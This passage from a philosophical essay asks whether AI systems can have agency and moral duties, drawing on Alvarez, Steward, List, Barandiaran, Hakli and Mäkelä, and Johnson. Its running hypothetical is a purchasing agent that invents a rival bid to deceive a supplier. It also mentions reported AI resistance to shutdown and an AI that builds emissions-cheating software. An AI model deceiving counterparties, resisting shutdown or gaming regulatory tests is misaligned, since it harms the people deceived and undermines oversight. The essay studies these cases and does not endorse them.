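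It is also unclear how far Aristotle supports the modern theory. Campbell (2026), in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*, argues that Aristotle did not recognise a single power by which a doctor can either heal or harm, or one by which a doctor can either heal or not heal. On this reading, exercising medical knowledge is just contemplating health or sickness, and changing the patient also requires other powers, such as desire. The claim that agents need a power to act or refrain therefore has to be judged on its modern defences.

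### Agency as a two-way power

Alvarez's *Agency and Two-way Powers* explains a two-way power as the ability and the opportunity both to do something and to refrain. An ability is internal to the person and involves knowing how, while an opportunity is external. A cook who has run out of eggs still has the ability to make an omelette but lacks the opportunity. Once she has eggs and a pan, it is up to her whether she makes one. But if there is a noise and her ears are working, she will hear it, so Alvarez counts hearing as a one-way power.

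People often say that they had no choice when, on this account, they did. Suppose a mother runs into a burning house to save her children. Alvarez points out that she would have stayed outside if someone had told her that going in would make their deaths more likely. So she was able to refrain but had no motive to, and an agent can have an ability without having a motive to use it. The purchasing agent might pass a similar test, since perhaps it would have reported the real bids if it had read that the supplier checks every claim. But a grass fire also stops when it rains, so the test shows an ability to refrain only if the agent responds to the new information as a reason and not just as a different input.

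Because Alvarez limits her account to individual human beings, a defender of the exemption argument who uses it against machines has to add a premise:

*Nothing can have duties unless it has the same two-way power that makes human beings agents.*

Alvarez's account gives little support to this premise. It is based on what things people do, such as opening a door, keeping silent, or letting a bird out of its cage, have in common. A duty to tell the truth does seem pointless for a being that could not do otherwise. That is a reason to require some ability to do otherwise, but it does not show that the ability must be the human kind.

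Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, defends a more demanding version that covers many animals as well as people. She thinks that to act is to settle something that was open until then. A woman in a chair can stand up now or stay seated, and she settles which of these happens. If earlier events had made it inevitable that she would stand, she would have nothing left to settle. On her view, an agent must therefore be able to act or not act at a given moment, with everything before that moment the same. This is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

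Steward adds that we attribute such powers only to living things, and suggests that life may have brought a new kind of power into the world. If she is right, premises 2 and 3 of the exemption argument are both true. But she presents this as an idea worth exploring and doesn't claim to have proved it. We also formed our habits of attributing powers by dealing with animals, plants and simple tools, so those habits are weak evidence about software that negotiates.

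The best-known objection to requiring an ability to do otherwise comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a typical example, Jones kills Smith of his own accord, but if he had not, a man called Black would have interfered with his brain to make him do it. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems fully responsible. Steward replies that "kill" has two meanings here. Jones could not have avoided being a cause of Smith's death, any more than his axe could, but he could have avoided killing Smith by his own act. The same distinction would apply if the company had a second program ready to turn any honest email from its purchasing agent into a false one. The supplier would have received a false message either way, but it would still matter whether the agent could have avoided writing one itself.

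### Frost's dilemma

The philosopher Kim Frost has argued that two-way powers may not be a special kind of power. His argument, which Steward quotes, assumes that we distinguish powers by what they are powers to do. Take the supposed two-way power to cry or refrain from crying. If a single description covers everything that counts as exercising it, the power is really a one-way power. For example, refraining might be a special kind of acting, in which case the person has a power to act. Having two ways to exercise that power would not make it a two-way power, just as being able to cry on any day of the week does not make crying a seven-way power. If no single description covers both crying and refraining, the person has two one-way powers, one to cry and one to refrain. Either way, two-way powers cannot distinguish agents from everything else.

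This matters for machines because they have many one-way powers. A thermostat, for example, has one power to switch the heating on and another to leave it off. If a two-way power is only a pair of powers like these, it is unclear what the purchasing agent is supposed to lack.

Alvarez had already argued against treating the ability to act or refrain as a pair of one-way powers. A one-way power must operate when its conditions are met. If a cook had one such power to make an omelette and another not to make one, then given eggs and a pan, the cook would have to do both, which is impossible.

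In reply to Frost, Steward accepts that agency is exercised only by acting. For her, the "two ways" are the ways things might go when an agent has the opportunity to act. A woman who stays silent is not exercising her power to sing, but when she does sing, the singing is her own action only because she need not have sung. This also explains why there are exactly two ways, since an agent who can do something will either do it or not.

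This escapes the dilemma, but it depends entirely on the claim that both ways really are open. Many of Steward's opponents deny this because they think only one way is left once the list of conditions includes the woman's reasons and the state of her brain.

Steward also questions whether things described by the same verb have the same power. A doctor and a drug can both cure malaria, but the doctor does it by examining the patient and deciding what to prescribe. She suggests that these may be two powers with one name. Similarly, a human buyer and a misprinted price list can both deceive a supplier. Knowing that the purchasing agent deceived the supplier is not enough to determine whether it resembles the buyer or the price list.

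Frost returns to Aristotle for his own solution. He gives up the assumption that exercising a power always means doing what it is a power to do. Medicine is a power to heal, but a poisoner with medical training uses the same understanding and reverses the steps. The same reasoning explains both results, so both come from one power. Steward doubts that this works generally, because it is hard to say what the opposite of knowledge of French or chemistry would be.

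Frost's model suits the purchasing agent fairly well, since an agent that knows which bid is lowest also knows which statements about it would be false. But the model gives the exemption argument little support. According to the *Introduction*, Frost now concludes that Aristotle's account of two-way powers has little to do with freedom. Someone who adopts his model keeps a power with two opposite uses, but still needs another argument that an agent must be able to refrain in exactly the same circumstances.

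### Buckareff's reduction

In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff agrees that people can truly describe themselves as having two-way powers, but thinks these powers consist of ordinary one-way powers working together. A molecule's power to bond comes from its atoms' powers and arrangement, and he thinks a person's power to decide comes from the person's parts in much the same way.

In his example, a dinner guest, Soren, craves cherry pie but also wants to avoid empty calories. He believes he can eat the pie or decline it, and he intends to decide. The powers on each side are evenly matched at first. Then the smell of the pie strengthens one side, or a full stomach strengthens the other, and he forms an intention. He could have decided differently, because the powers that favoured the other decision were there all along. Opposing powers can weaken or cancel each other, so Soren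 will not both eat the pie and decline it, as Alvarez's argument might suggest he would. If the powers cancel completely, he makes no decision.

Buckareff's main complaint about irreducible two-way powers is that they leave it unclear how reasons explain what people do. If Soren's reasons do not activate his power to decide, his decision looks like the decay of a uranium atom. E. J. Lowe, who believed in such powers, compared critics who wanted a deeper explanation to children who do not know when to stop asking why, which does little to answer the complaint. Buckareff also argues that irreducible two-way powers would make the mind a partly non-physical object, but this relies on a disputed step from non-physical properties to non-physical objects, and he admits he argues for it quickly.

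Buckareff's opponents can object that he is no longer talking about two-way powers. If the balance of powers leaves Soren only one possible decision, then Soren's power works like the fire's, with a longer list of conditions. Buckareff's account allows for causes that do not guarantee their effects, so he does not insist that the balance determines the decision. But he thinks the presence of the outweighed powers is enough for a two-way power, and Steward does not.

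If Buckareff is right, a machine could in principle have a two-way power, because nothing in his account requires the parts to be alive. The purchasing agent may well have competing tendencies to report the real bids and to invent one. But Soren's parts include beliefs, desires and an intention to make up his mind, so someone would still have to show that the software has these or something with the same function.

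### List's case for free will in machines

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that machines can have free will in the sense that matters in ordinary life and in court. A judge who asks whether someone broke a contract freely is not asking whether they suspended the laws of nature. The judge wants to know whether they were, say, sleepwalking. List thinks that free will has three conditions:

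- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

List's conditions for free will do not include consciousness. To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List follows Dennett and asks whether we explain its behaviour best by assuming that it does. List argues that we can treat a successful explanation as evidence that the system really has free will, rather than that observers merely attribute it, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

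His argument for alternatives begins with how we explain choices. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one. Without options, there would be no choice to explain. So if the best explanation of the purchasing agent's email refers to its beliefs and goals, that explanation presupposes that the agent had options.

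A case from John Locke suggests that this argument proves less than it seems to. A man wakes up in a room with someone he has been longing to talk to and stays, not knowing that the door is locked. We explain his staying by what he wanted and the options he thought he had, even though he could not have left. The explanation's success shows only that he believed he could leave. Alvarez says that his action was choosing to stay, and that he could have chosen to leave even though he would have failed. List could say the same about a machine, but he would then need a reason to think that it could have chosen otherwise.

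List's reason is that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose we say that the purchasing agent is seeking a low price, has read the supplier's email and has no rival bid on its list. A vast number of exact hardware states fit this description. Some lead to an invented bid and others to a polite request for a discount. Only one message can follow from the exact hardware state, but either is possible given the description of the agent. List holds that the possibilities at the level of the agent are the ones relevant to free will, for humans as much as for machines.

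But things that are not agents can also have this kind of openness. As we normally describe a coin toss, the coin can land either way, even if its exact motion fixes the result, and nobody thinks the coin could have chosen otherwise. So the levels argument shows that determinism at a lower level does not rule out alternatives, but those alternatives are options only if the system is an agent. List's case therefore depends mainly on his first condition.

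He does use that condition to exclude simple machines. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move it thinks best, but we can explain it equally well as a device that follows a fixed rule from one position to the next. A thermostat is similar. List would ascribe free will to a system only where explaining it as an agent is better than the alternatives, and he thinks this could be true of an AI system too complex to explain in any other way. But engineers might later find a simple mechanical explanation of the purchasing agent, and it would be odd if the agent lost its free will because of their discovery. List can avoid this by treating explanations as evidence about whether a system has free will. The engineers would then have learned that the agent never had it, and any present judgment about a complicated machine would be provisional.

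List holds that a machine would need moral agency as well as free will to be morally responsible. Moral agency includes a capacity for moral thinking, which he doubts that other animals have. If his argument works, it removes one ground for exempting machines from moral norms.

### What made the difference to the message

List defines causal control by difference-making, which for a mental state and an action comes to two conditions:

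1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without the intention she would not have raised it, and with the same intention at a similar meeting she would raise it again. Her action did not depend on the exact state of her brain, because if a few neurons had fired differently, she would still have meant to vote yes and raised her arm. List concludes that the intention can be the difference-maker even though the brain carries it out.

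The exact pattern of electrical states in the hardware when the purchasing agent wrote the email is one candidate for what made the difference to its claim about a rival bid. It probably fails for the same reason the exact brain state does. An extra space in the supplier's message would have changed the pattern, but the agent would most likely still have made the same claim.

Another candidate is the company's instruction to get the lowest possible price. Without it, the agent would presumably not have been haggling, so the first condition holds. But if the agent asks for a discount honestly in most similar negotiations under the same instruction, the second condition fails. The instruction helped cause the message, but it does not explain why the agent invented a bid when it could have asked honestly.

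The most important candidate for List's purposes is an internal state that represents a goal, such as getting the supplier to believe in a lower bid. To test it, researchers would have to find such a state, suppress it, and rerun the negotiation to see whether the false claim disappears. They would then have to produce the state in other negotiations to see whether similar claims appear. If both happened, the state would be a difference-maker. If the agent kept inventing bids with the state suppressed, that would favour Hattiangadi's view that the agent was reproducing a pattern common in haggling emails.

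Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because a state that amounted to "write like a pushy buyer" could pass both conditions without representing the supplier's beliefs. Researchers could check for this by letting the agent learn that the supplier can see the list of bids. An agent trying to mislead the supplier should then drop the claim, whereas one only imitating pushy buyers might well keep it.

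The two conditions also concern what an agent would do, but a language model may do different things when given the same input, so in practice researchers would have to compare frequencies. If the agent invented a bid in 90 of 100 runs with the state and 2 of 100 without it, the state would plainly matter, although neither condition would strictly hold.

### Random sampling

The variation comes from how language models write. At each step the network gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can adjust how strongly the program favours likelier words, or make it always take the likeliest one. With random picks, the same negotiation might produce an invented bid on one run and an honest request on the next, which looks like the ability to do otherwise.

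The picks are usually not random in Steward's sense. The program calculates them from a starting number, and it will make the same picks again if the starting number, input and arithmetic are the same. Engineers could instead use a truly random physical source, such as radioactive decay, but this would not satisfy Steward either. In 2012 she thought a piece of radium might have a two-way power to emit a particle or not at a given moment, but she now thinks this was a mistake. Nothing about the radium at that moment explains why the particle leaves just then, so the radium is not exercising a power to emit it at that time. Similarly, if a random pick tips the purchasing agent from an honest message to a false one, the pick is something that happens to the agent.

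The comparison with radium applies only to the random selection of an output. The network and what it has read determine the probabilities, so if the agent would invent a bid in 99 runs out of 100, chance has little to do with the message.

An agent may have the power to do something even if there is no chance that it will. Buckareff quotes an earlier paper in which Steward says that people can have the power to do things that their own wants and principles rule out. For example, an honest buyer who would never invent a bid still has the power to invent one. If this is right, the share of runs with a false bid measures how inclined the purchasing agent is to deceive, not whether it could have refrained.

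On List's account, an agent can have options without randomness. If the purchasing agent has options at the level of its goals and beliefs, it still has them when engineers set the program to choose the most likely word every time. Random choices can be useful to an agent that drafts several messages and compares them before sending one. They supply the candidates, as stray thoughts do for a person, but any control the agent has comes from comparing them.

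### Deterministic chips and deterministic brains

Anyone who exempts the purchasing agent because its chips are deterministic should also exempt people if their brains turn out to be deterministic. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, meaning they think free will is compatible with determinism. Deterministic hardware is a reason to exempt a machine only if they are wrong, and in that case human agency also depends on facts about the brain that nobody has established.

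Steward's position lets her treat the two cases differently. She is confident that there are agents, and takes this as a reason to think determinism is false. Alvarez notes that the argument seems to settle a question about the physical world without any physics, which many people will find hard to accept. The argument also starts from our confidence that people and animals act. Nobody is entitled to the same confidence about the purchasing agent, so even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think the purchasing agent's behaviour is open too.

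Engineers can also replay a computer, which they cannot do with a brain. They can save the purchasing agent's state, run it again from the same point with the same random seed, and watch it invent the same bid. The replay makes it obvious that the software is deterministic, which compatibilists never denied. If a human buyer's brain were deterministic, a buyer returned to the same state would write the same email again too.

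Making the chips indeterministic would not satisfy Steward either, because radium decays at random and she still denies that it has a two-way power. She would object that the purchasing agent is not a living thing, whether or not its chips were deterministic.

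## The view that an agent must have goals of its own

Steward suggests that life may have brought the power to act into the world, but this leaves open which feature of living things would matter. One proposal is that they have something at stake. A bacterium dies if it finds no sugar, whereas nothing happens to an automated purchasing agent that fails to get a discount. On this view, machines lack the power to have goals of their own.

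Philosophers disagree about what makes a goal a system's own. Some think the system must keep itself in existence, so that things can go well or badly for it. Others think it depends on where the goal came from, and argue that a goal installed by a designer still belongs to the designer.

### Having something at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that large language models are not autonomous agents. They draw on the enactive approach, which holds that minds develop out of the activity by which living bodies sustain themselves and deal with their surroundings. They set three conditions for agency:

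- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its environment.
- Normativity: what the system needs in order to keep going determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its dealings with the environment by those norms, so that it is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the molecules it consists of and the membrane around them. Sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to make them, and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. It steers towards more sugar, so the bacterium itself produces the movement. By contrast, when a nurse gives a hospital patient what the patient needs, the nurse is the one who acts.

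People pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival. Barandiaran and Almendros explain this by treating a person's habits as a second self-sustaining system. A habit lasts because someone keeps exercising it, and habits together form an identity with its own standards. For example, someone may struggle to get a sentence right because he sees himself as a philosopher. Without this second system, the theory would imply that a woman who writes a will is not acting on a goal of her own, since nothing in the will can keep her alive.

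Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models lack individuality and normativity. Engineers build the model, operators keep it running, and nothing it writes changes the network. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it calculates. The model also does not set its own standards, since people defined the error that training reduced, and the model loses nothing when it gets something wrong.

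It is harder to say whether a model meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until someone prompts it, but each word it writes becomes part of its input. A purchasing agent that writes itself a plan therefore creates some of the circumstances it later responds to. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the machine more of a source of what happens. But because it doesn't meet the other two conditions, they would still call the email about the rival bid an operation, which observers can interpret as serving a goal, rather than an action.

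As a sign that models have no standards of their own, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model can often find its mistakes when asked but never notices them unprompted. This is no longer generally true. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, learned through reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to stop partway through a problem and recheck its steps. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss such models and hold that training gives the models' reasoning the structure of purposeful thought without any concern for reaching the goal. Their case therefore depends on this lack of concern, and a model's ability to correct itself is poor evidence for or against its having standards of its own.

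They also grant that language models easily qualify as agents on theories that define the mind by how it processes representations. They find such theories too permissive, because not every output is an action. But a functionalist can agree and, like Davidson, count an output as an action only if beliefs and desires caused it in the right way. So their objection shows that agency requires more than output, but not that it requires a self-sustaining body or identity.

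The bacterium is also an awkward example for the exemption argument, because it meets all three of the account's conditions and has no duties. Having something at stake is therefore not enough for moral agency, though it might still be necessary. Suppose the company made the purchasing agent pay for its own server time out of the discounts it won, and let it shut down when the money ran out. The agent still would not produce its own parts, but a failed negotiation would now threaten its existence. That threat would give it a reason to invent bids, and it is hard to see how it would also give it a duty not to.

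A defender could answer that only a being to which things matter can understand what the loss means to the supplier. But this is very close to Véliz's argument about sentience, and Semler's reply to her applies here too.

### Goals that a designer installed

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic agency, which is responding to an environment in pursuit of a goal, from the autonomous agency of mature human beings. They argue that current AI systems have neither, because these systems optimise objectives that people set in advance.

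This objection is hard to sustain for basic agency, because their example of a basic agent is also a bacterium. The bacterium did not choose survival as its goal and cannot change it. If getting its goal from elsewhere disqualifies the machine, it should disqualify the bacterium too. They could reply that the bacterium's goal is its own because the bacterium maintains itself, but then their argument no longer depends on where the goal came from.

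Origin matters more in Formosa and colleagues' account of autonomous agency. On this account, an autonomous agent sets and ranks its own goals, can examine and change its values, and has a worthwhile range of options. A man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later, an example they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz, lacks such a range. The agent's values must also be authentic, and values that result from manipulation or oppression are not. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression because training imposes values on the systems, often including human biases, and the systems cannot critically revise those values.

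The comparison does not support a full exemption. A man brought up in a brutal sect may be less autonomous than other people, and they may blame him less, but most would still say he ought not to cheat a customer. Formosa and colleagues also do not claim that every possible machine is exempt. They allow that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency, even without consciousness.

### Design as manipulation

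Hakli and Mäkelä made a more general argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They observed that philosophers usually name a capacity that robots lack, and that engineers then promise to build it into the next robot. So they assumed for the sake of argument that robots could have all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on values. They argued that these robots might still not be responsible for what they do, because of how they acquired the capacities.

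The argument for this view relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works at philosophy twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life, and many other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now enjoys the long days, and when she reflects on her values she approves of them, just as Ann does. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, autonomy depends on a person's history as well as their present state of mind.

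Unlike a new robot, Beth had earlier values for the brainwashers to override. But Mele extends the point to a being that a devil creates with its values already in place. Those values are compelled if the being cannot get rid of them and did not arrange to have them. Hakli and Mäkelä think this describes robots. A robot may learn things its makers never foresaw, but it cannot learn without some objective, such as a reward to maximise, and it cannot discard that objective.

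Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to covert manipulation. Suppose someone secretly blocks every option a man has except various ways of hurting his neighbour. The man can still be responsible if he hurts the neighbour in a way he genuinely wants to, but not if the manipulator has made him unable to want anything else. Courtenage thinks design is like the second case, because builders need assurance that the machine will pursue their goal and so must shape how it chooses.

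The manipulation argument can be set out like this:

1. An agent is not responsible for an action that stems from values it did not arrange to have and cannot get rid of.
2. Designers give a machine its basic values, and the machine cannot get rid of them.
3. Everything a machine does stems from those values.

Therefore, a machine is not responsible for anything it does.

Courtenage calls design an excuse, but an excuse that covers everything a machine will ever do is an exemption, though only from blame. The story of Beth makes sense only because she is still an agent, who writes papers and gives reasons for writing them. If she breaks a promise to a friend so that she can finish a paper, we might blame the dean instead of her, but she still had a duty to keep the promise. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that engineered robots would not be moral agents, because they take moral agency to include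 being fit to be held responsible. If something can be a moral agent without being fit to be held responsible, the purchasing agent might have had a duty not to invent the bid even if nobody could fairly blame it.

The argument might also exempt companies, since their founders design them. Hakli and Mäkelä accept something close to this, and think it unfair to hold a group itself responsible. Courtenage does not accept that companies are exempt, because their members have wills that the founders did not design, and those members can give a company new aims. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä repeat the argument about robots and also consider whether people and robots together could form a responsible group.

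Premise 2 needs some revision before it applies to a language model. Developers use a reward during training to adjust the network's parameters. The finished purchasing agent does not receive that reward and need not represent it anywhere. If it has any values, they are tendencies produced by those adjustments, and they may not be the ones the developers wanted. But the agent did not give itself these tendencies and usually cannot remove them, so a weaker version of the premise may still hold.

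### Upbringing and evolution

Premise 1 seems to exempt human beings as well. Nobody chooses the values they grow up with, and most parents could not stop loving their children if they tried. These cases support Sebo's warning, in Facal's record of the symposium, against setting stricter standards for AI than for people.

Hakli and Mäkelä expected this reply. They object to the kind of outside influence that determined the robot's character, not to outside determination itself, which may be true of everyone. They imagine a tyrannical soldier whose son absorbs his values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, the son grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that we can even imagine this story about a robot.

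The story shows that people can sometimes discard the values they were brought up with. But this concerns what the son can do, whereas the manipulation argument was supposed to depend on an agent's history. A robot that turned against war would still have been engineered, and Hakli and Mäkelä would have to say whether that still mattered. Some mercenaries, too, could never change in this way, and few people would excuse them for it.

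Courtenage denies that a machine could escape its design by rewriting its own code, because it would decide what to rewrite on the basis of the original design. His reason is true, but the mercenary's son also questioned his father's values with a conscience and an intelligence that he owed to his genes and upbringing. Nobody would be free if starting from given materials ruled out freedom.

Some philosophers accept that consequence. Derk Pereboom describes a man called Plum who commits a murder in four versions of the same story. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment, and in the second they program him at the beginning of his life. In the third, his community trains him rigorously as a child, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between one version and the next, and concludes that Plum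 does not deserve blame in any of them. On his view, neither the purchasing agent nor a human buyer whose choices are determined deserves blame, so it makes no difference that one is a machine.

### What a designer's intention might add

The best answer to Sebo is that designers, unlike evolution, aim at a result. Parents do too, but children resist them and pick up values elsewhere. A designer tests the machine and adjusts it until it matches the plan. The machine's values therefore depend on what someone else wants in a way that an adult's values usually do not.

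Hakli and Mäkelä cannot use this answer as their argument stands, because they say that a compelled value need not come from an agent. If a blind process can compel values, evolution can too. To treat people and machines differently, they would have to limit premise 1 to values that someone intended the agent to have.

Another of Mele's examples tests whether intention matters. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom because she has worked out that it will become a man, Ernie, who will do a certain thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up with ordinary powers of self-control and does it after thinking it over rationally. A second man might grow from a naturally formed egg with the same makeup, live the same life, and do the same thing for the same reasons. It's hard to see how Diana's plan could make Ernie less responsible than this man, when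 it made no difference to anything Ernie thought or did. The plan may well make Diana responsible too, but this does not remove Ernie's responsibility.

Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, uses philosophers' replies to such cases to argue that designed machines could be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, though building one would be harder under some theories than others. Mele (2025) considers whether responsible agents must have a certain kind of history or must only lack a certain kind. The difference matters for agents who have only just come into existence, since they have no history of acting. If agents need the right history, a new machine could not be responsible for its first act, but it might acquire a suitable history later. If they only need to lack the wrong history, a new machine's responsibility depends on whether its training counts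 as the wrong kind.

Ongoing control is a more promising difference than the original intention. Diana never interferes again, but the company can read its agent's messages, change its instructions and replace the model whenever it likes. Few adults are subject to comparable control. This would be a reason to exempt supervised machines, but it would weaken as supervision decreased, much as children become more answerable for their actions when they leave home.

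An appeal to intention also fails to cover the behaviour that people most want to blame someone for. The company wanted low prices, but nobody wanted the purchasing agent to invent a bid. If values excuse a machine only when a designer intended them, the agent would have an excuse for haggling but not for the lie. A defender can say that the lie was a by-product of the design, but upbringing and evolution also produce unintended by-products.

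Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. The example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from happy people. Courtenage suggests that there may be a threshold below which a designer's influence no longer removes responsibility, but does not say where it lies. If there is such a threshold, premise 1 does not hold for every implanted value, and whether the argument applies to a particular machine depends on how tightly it was designed.

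### Training, memory and sub-goals

Training controls a system more loosely than Formosa and colleagues suggest when they describe current systems as confined by pre-programmed objectives. Nobody wrote a rule telling the purchasing agent to mention rival bids. In Constitutional AI, a common training method, developers write a set of principles, have the model criticise and revise its own answers in light of them, and then train it on the revised answers. Unlike Beth, the model helps form its own tendencies, but it does not choose the principles. At the symposium, Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, saw rudimentary forms of identity, normativity and influence over the environment in systems that learn from rewards, but noted that designers still specify these systems' goals.

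Memory bears more directly on individuality. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. A purchasing agent that keeps notes for months is similar. If it notes that a supplier conceded when it mentioned a rival, it becomes more likely to try this again, and each success adds another note. Unlike the bare model's, its actions affect its later behavior, and the pattern sustains itself much as a habit does. But the notes remain on the disk whether or not the agent uses them, whereas a habit fades without practice. Long-running memory therefore brings the agent closer to the individuality that Barandiaran and Almendros require, but doesn't provide all of it.

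People at the symposium also discussed the apparent resistance of some advanced systems to being shut down. Some took it as a possible sign of emerging agency, and others replied that behaviour alone cannot establish a real desire. A purchasing agent might delay shutdown to finish an order. It would then be preserving itself as a means to an end, whereas the bacterium's self-preservation does not depend on any further task. Researchers could partly distinguish the two by ordering a shutdown when the agent has nothing left to do. If the agent still resisted, an unfinished order could not be the reason, although the agent might only be copying stories about machines that want to survive.

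An agent that breaks a task into steps also chooses sub-goals. The company told the purchasing agent to get the lowest price, but the agent itself came up with the step of making the supplier believe there was a lower bid. At the symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre objected that AI agents' goals come from outside. This is true of the price but not of this step. The step mattered only as a way to get the price, but the same could be true of a human buyer's lie, and the buyer could not defend himself by saying that the firm had set his target. He could have missed the target or objected to it, and we blame him because he should have given more weight to the truth. It would make sense to blame the purchasing agent for the same reason only if something in it could have counted against lying to get the price.

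## The view that machines are causes and only people are agents

Some philosophers think that looking for a missing power inside the machine leaves out the people who built it and put it to work. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She holds that how people design a computer makes a moral difference, but that the computer never acts on its own. On this view, the purchasing agent is exempt from moral norms, but people are still accountable for what happened to the supplier.

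### Johnson's argument

Johnson's test is a version of the causal theory of action, with five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on a being that it can help or harm.

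Computers can meet the last four conditions. States inside the purchasing agent produced an email, the email lowered a price, and the supplier lost money. Johnson thinks computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. She adds that even if a computer's states were called mental, none would be an intention to act, which she thinks comes from an agent's freedom.

Johnson shows what this intention adds by imagining two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires. Each believes that Mary is about to do something terrible, wants to stop her and has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom and admits that this makes human action somewhat mysterious.

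One reply is that some neural networks also behave in ways that nobody can predict. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability is like human freedom in the respect that matters morally. That is a good reason not to call a computer free, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because if we cannot know whether the two are alike, we cannot rule it out. Compatibilists would also object that freedom does not require unpredictability.

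### Landmines and learning programs

Johnson's more original claim is that moral philosophers have wrongly grouped artefacts with natural objects. She says that artefacts have intentionality, in a different sense from Searle's, because people design them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A search engine turns typed words into a list of results because a designer set it up to do so, even though the designer did not specify every list. A stick also behaves in regular ways when someone swings it at a rock, but nobody designed the stick.

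Suppose soldiers bury a landmine and, years after the battle, a child steps on it and dies. Although the mine can seem as morally neutral as a falling rock, since nobody is operating it when the child's weight makes it explode, people's intentions explain why it was there and why it went off. Its designers made it to explode under any weight above a certain level, and the soldiers chose the field, though none of them meant to kill this child.

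Johnson says the same about a more sophisticated program, which plants worms in vulnerable computers and learns from each attempt. In time, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks this makes no moral difference, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to. People who release something they do not fully understand put other people's interests at risk, and they should be careful about what they release.

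She also fears that calling computers agents would make people forget that someone designed them, and so discourage them from demanding better designs. Véliz has a similar worry, but such effects would not make the belief that computers are agents false.

### The Volkswagen case

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, developed this position using the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained software for cheating the agency's emissions test. The software used sensors to detect a test and then switched on equipment that reduced emissions. In ordinary driving it switched the equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

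The software had what Johnson and Verdicchio call causal agency, which means only that it had effects. The engineers and the top managers had intentional agency, the capacity to act on intentions, which the software lacked. They gave different accounts of the fraud. The managers said that the engineers realised the engines would not pass without expensive improvements, did not want to bring bad news, and added the software on their own. If that is true, the engineers intended to break the law and the managers may not have. But the managers had demanded that the engines both reach a certain level of performance and pass the test. Johnson and Verdicchio add that deliberately creating a culture in which engineers feared failure could also count as setting off the fraud.

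They call the combination triadic agency. A user wants something and delegates the task, a designer makes an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact brings about the result. The "user" is whoever commissions the artefact, which in this case means Volkswagen's managers rather than its drivers. All three contributed to the fraud, which would not have happened without the software. But only the people did wrong. The engineers wrote software to deceive a regulator, and the managers, at the least, set demands without making sure that anyone could meet them honestly.

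### When the designer is a machine

Johnson and Verdicchio then change the story so that an advanced AI replaces the engineers. The managers tell it to get the car through the test without raising the cost, and it reports that it has succeeded. The regulator then finds the same cheating software in the cars. The AI is now the designer, but Johnson and Verdicchio say it has only causal agency. They argue that it can't have been malicious or negligent, since both require intentions.

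Johnson and Verdicchio look for the people responsible by going back to the making of the AI. The managers were also the users in that earlier project, and human software engineers were the designers. The managers might have asked for a system that solved problems whether or not the solutions were legal. The engineers might have ignored an instruction to keep it within the law, or never asked whether it would have to follow any laws. If an AI had built the AI, the search would go back further. Johnson and Verdicchio think it always ends with a human decision, although the distance may make responsibility hard to assign.

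This shows that people are always involved, but not that the machine is exempt. The engineers at Volkswagen, like a human buyer given a price target, were responsible for how they pursued goals that others had set. If the AI is different, it must be because it has no intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio admit that they have no decisive evidence against the view that a computational state could be an intention, though they say its defenders have no evidence for it either.

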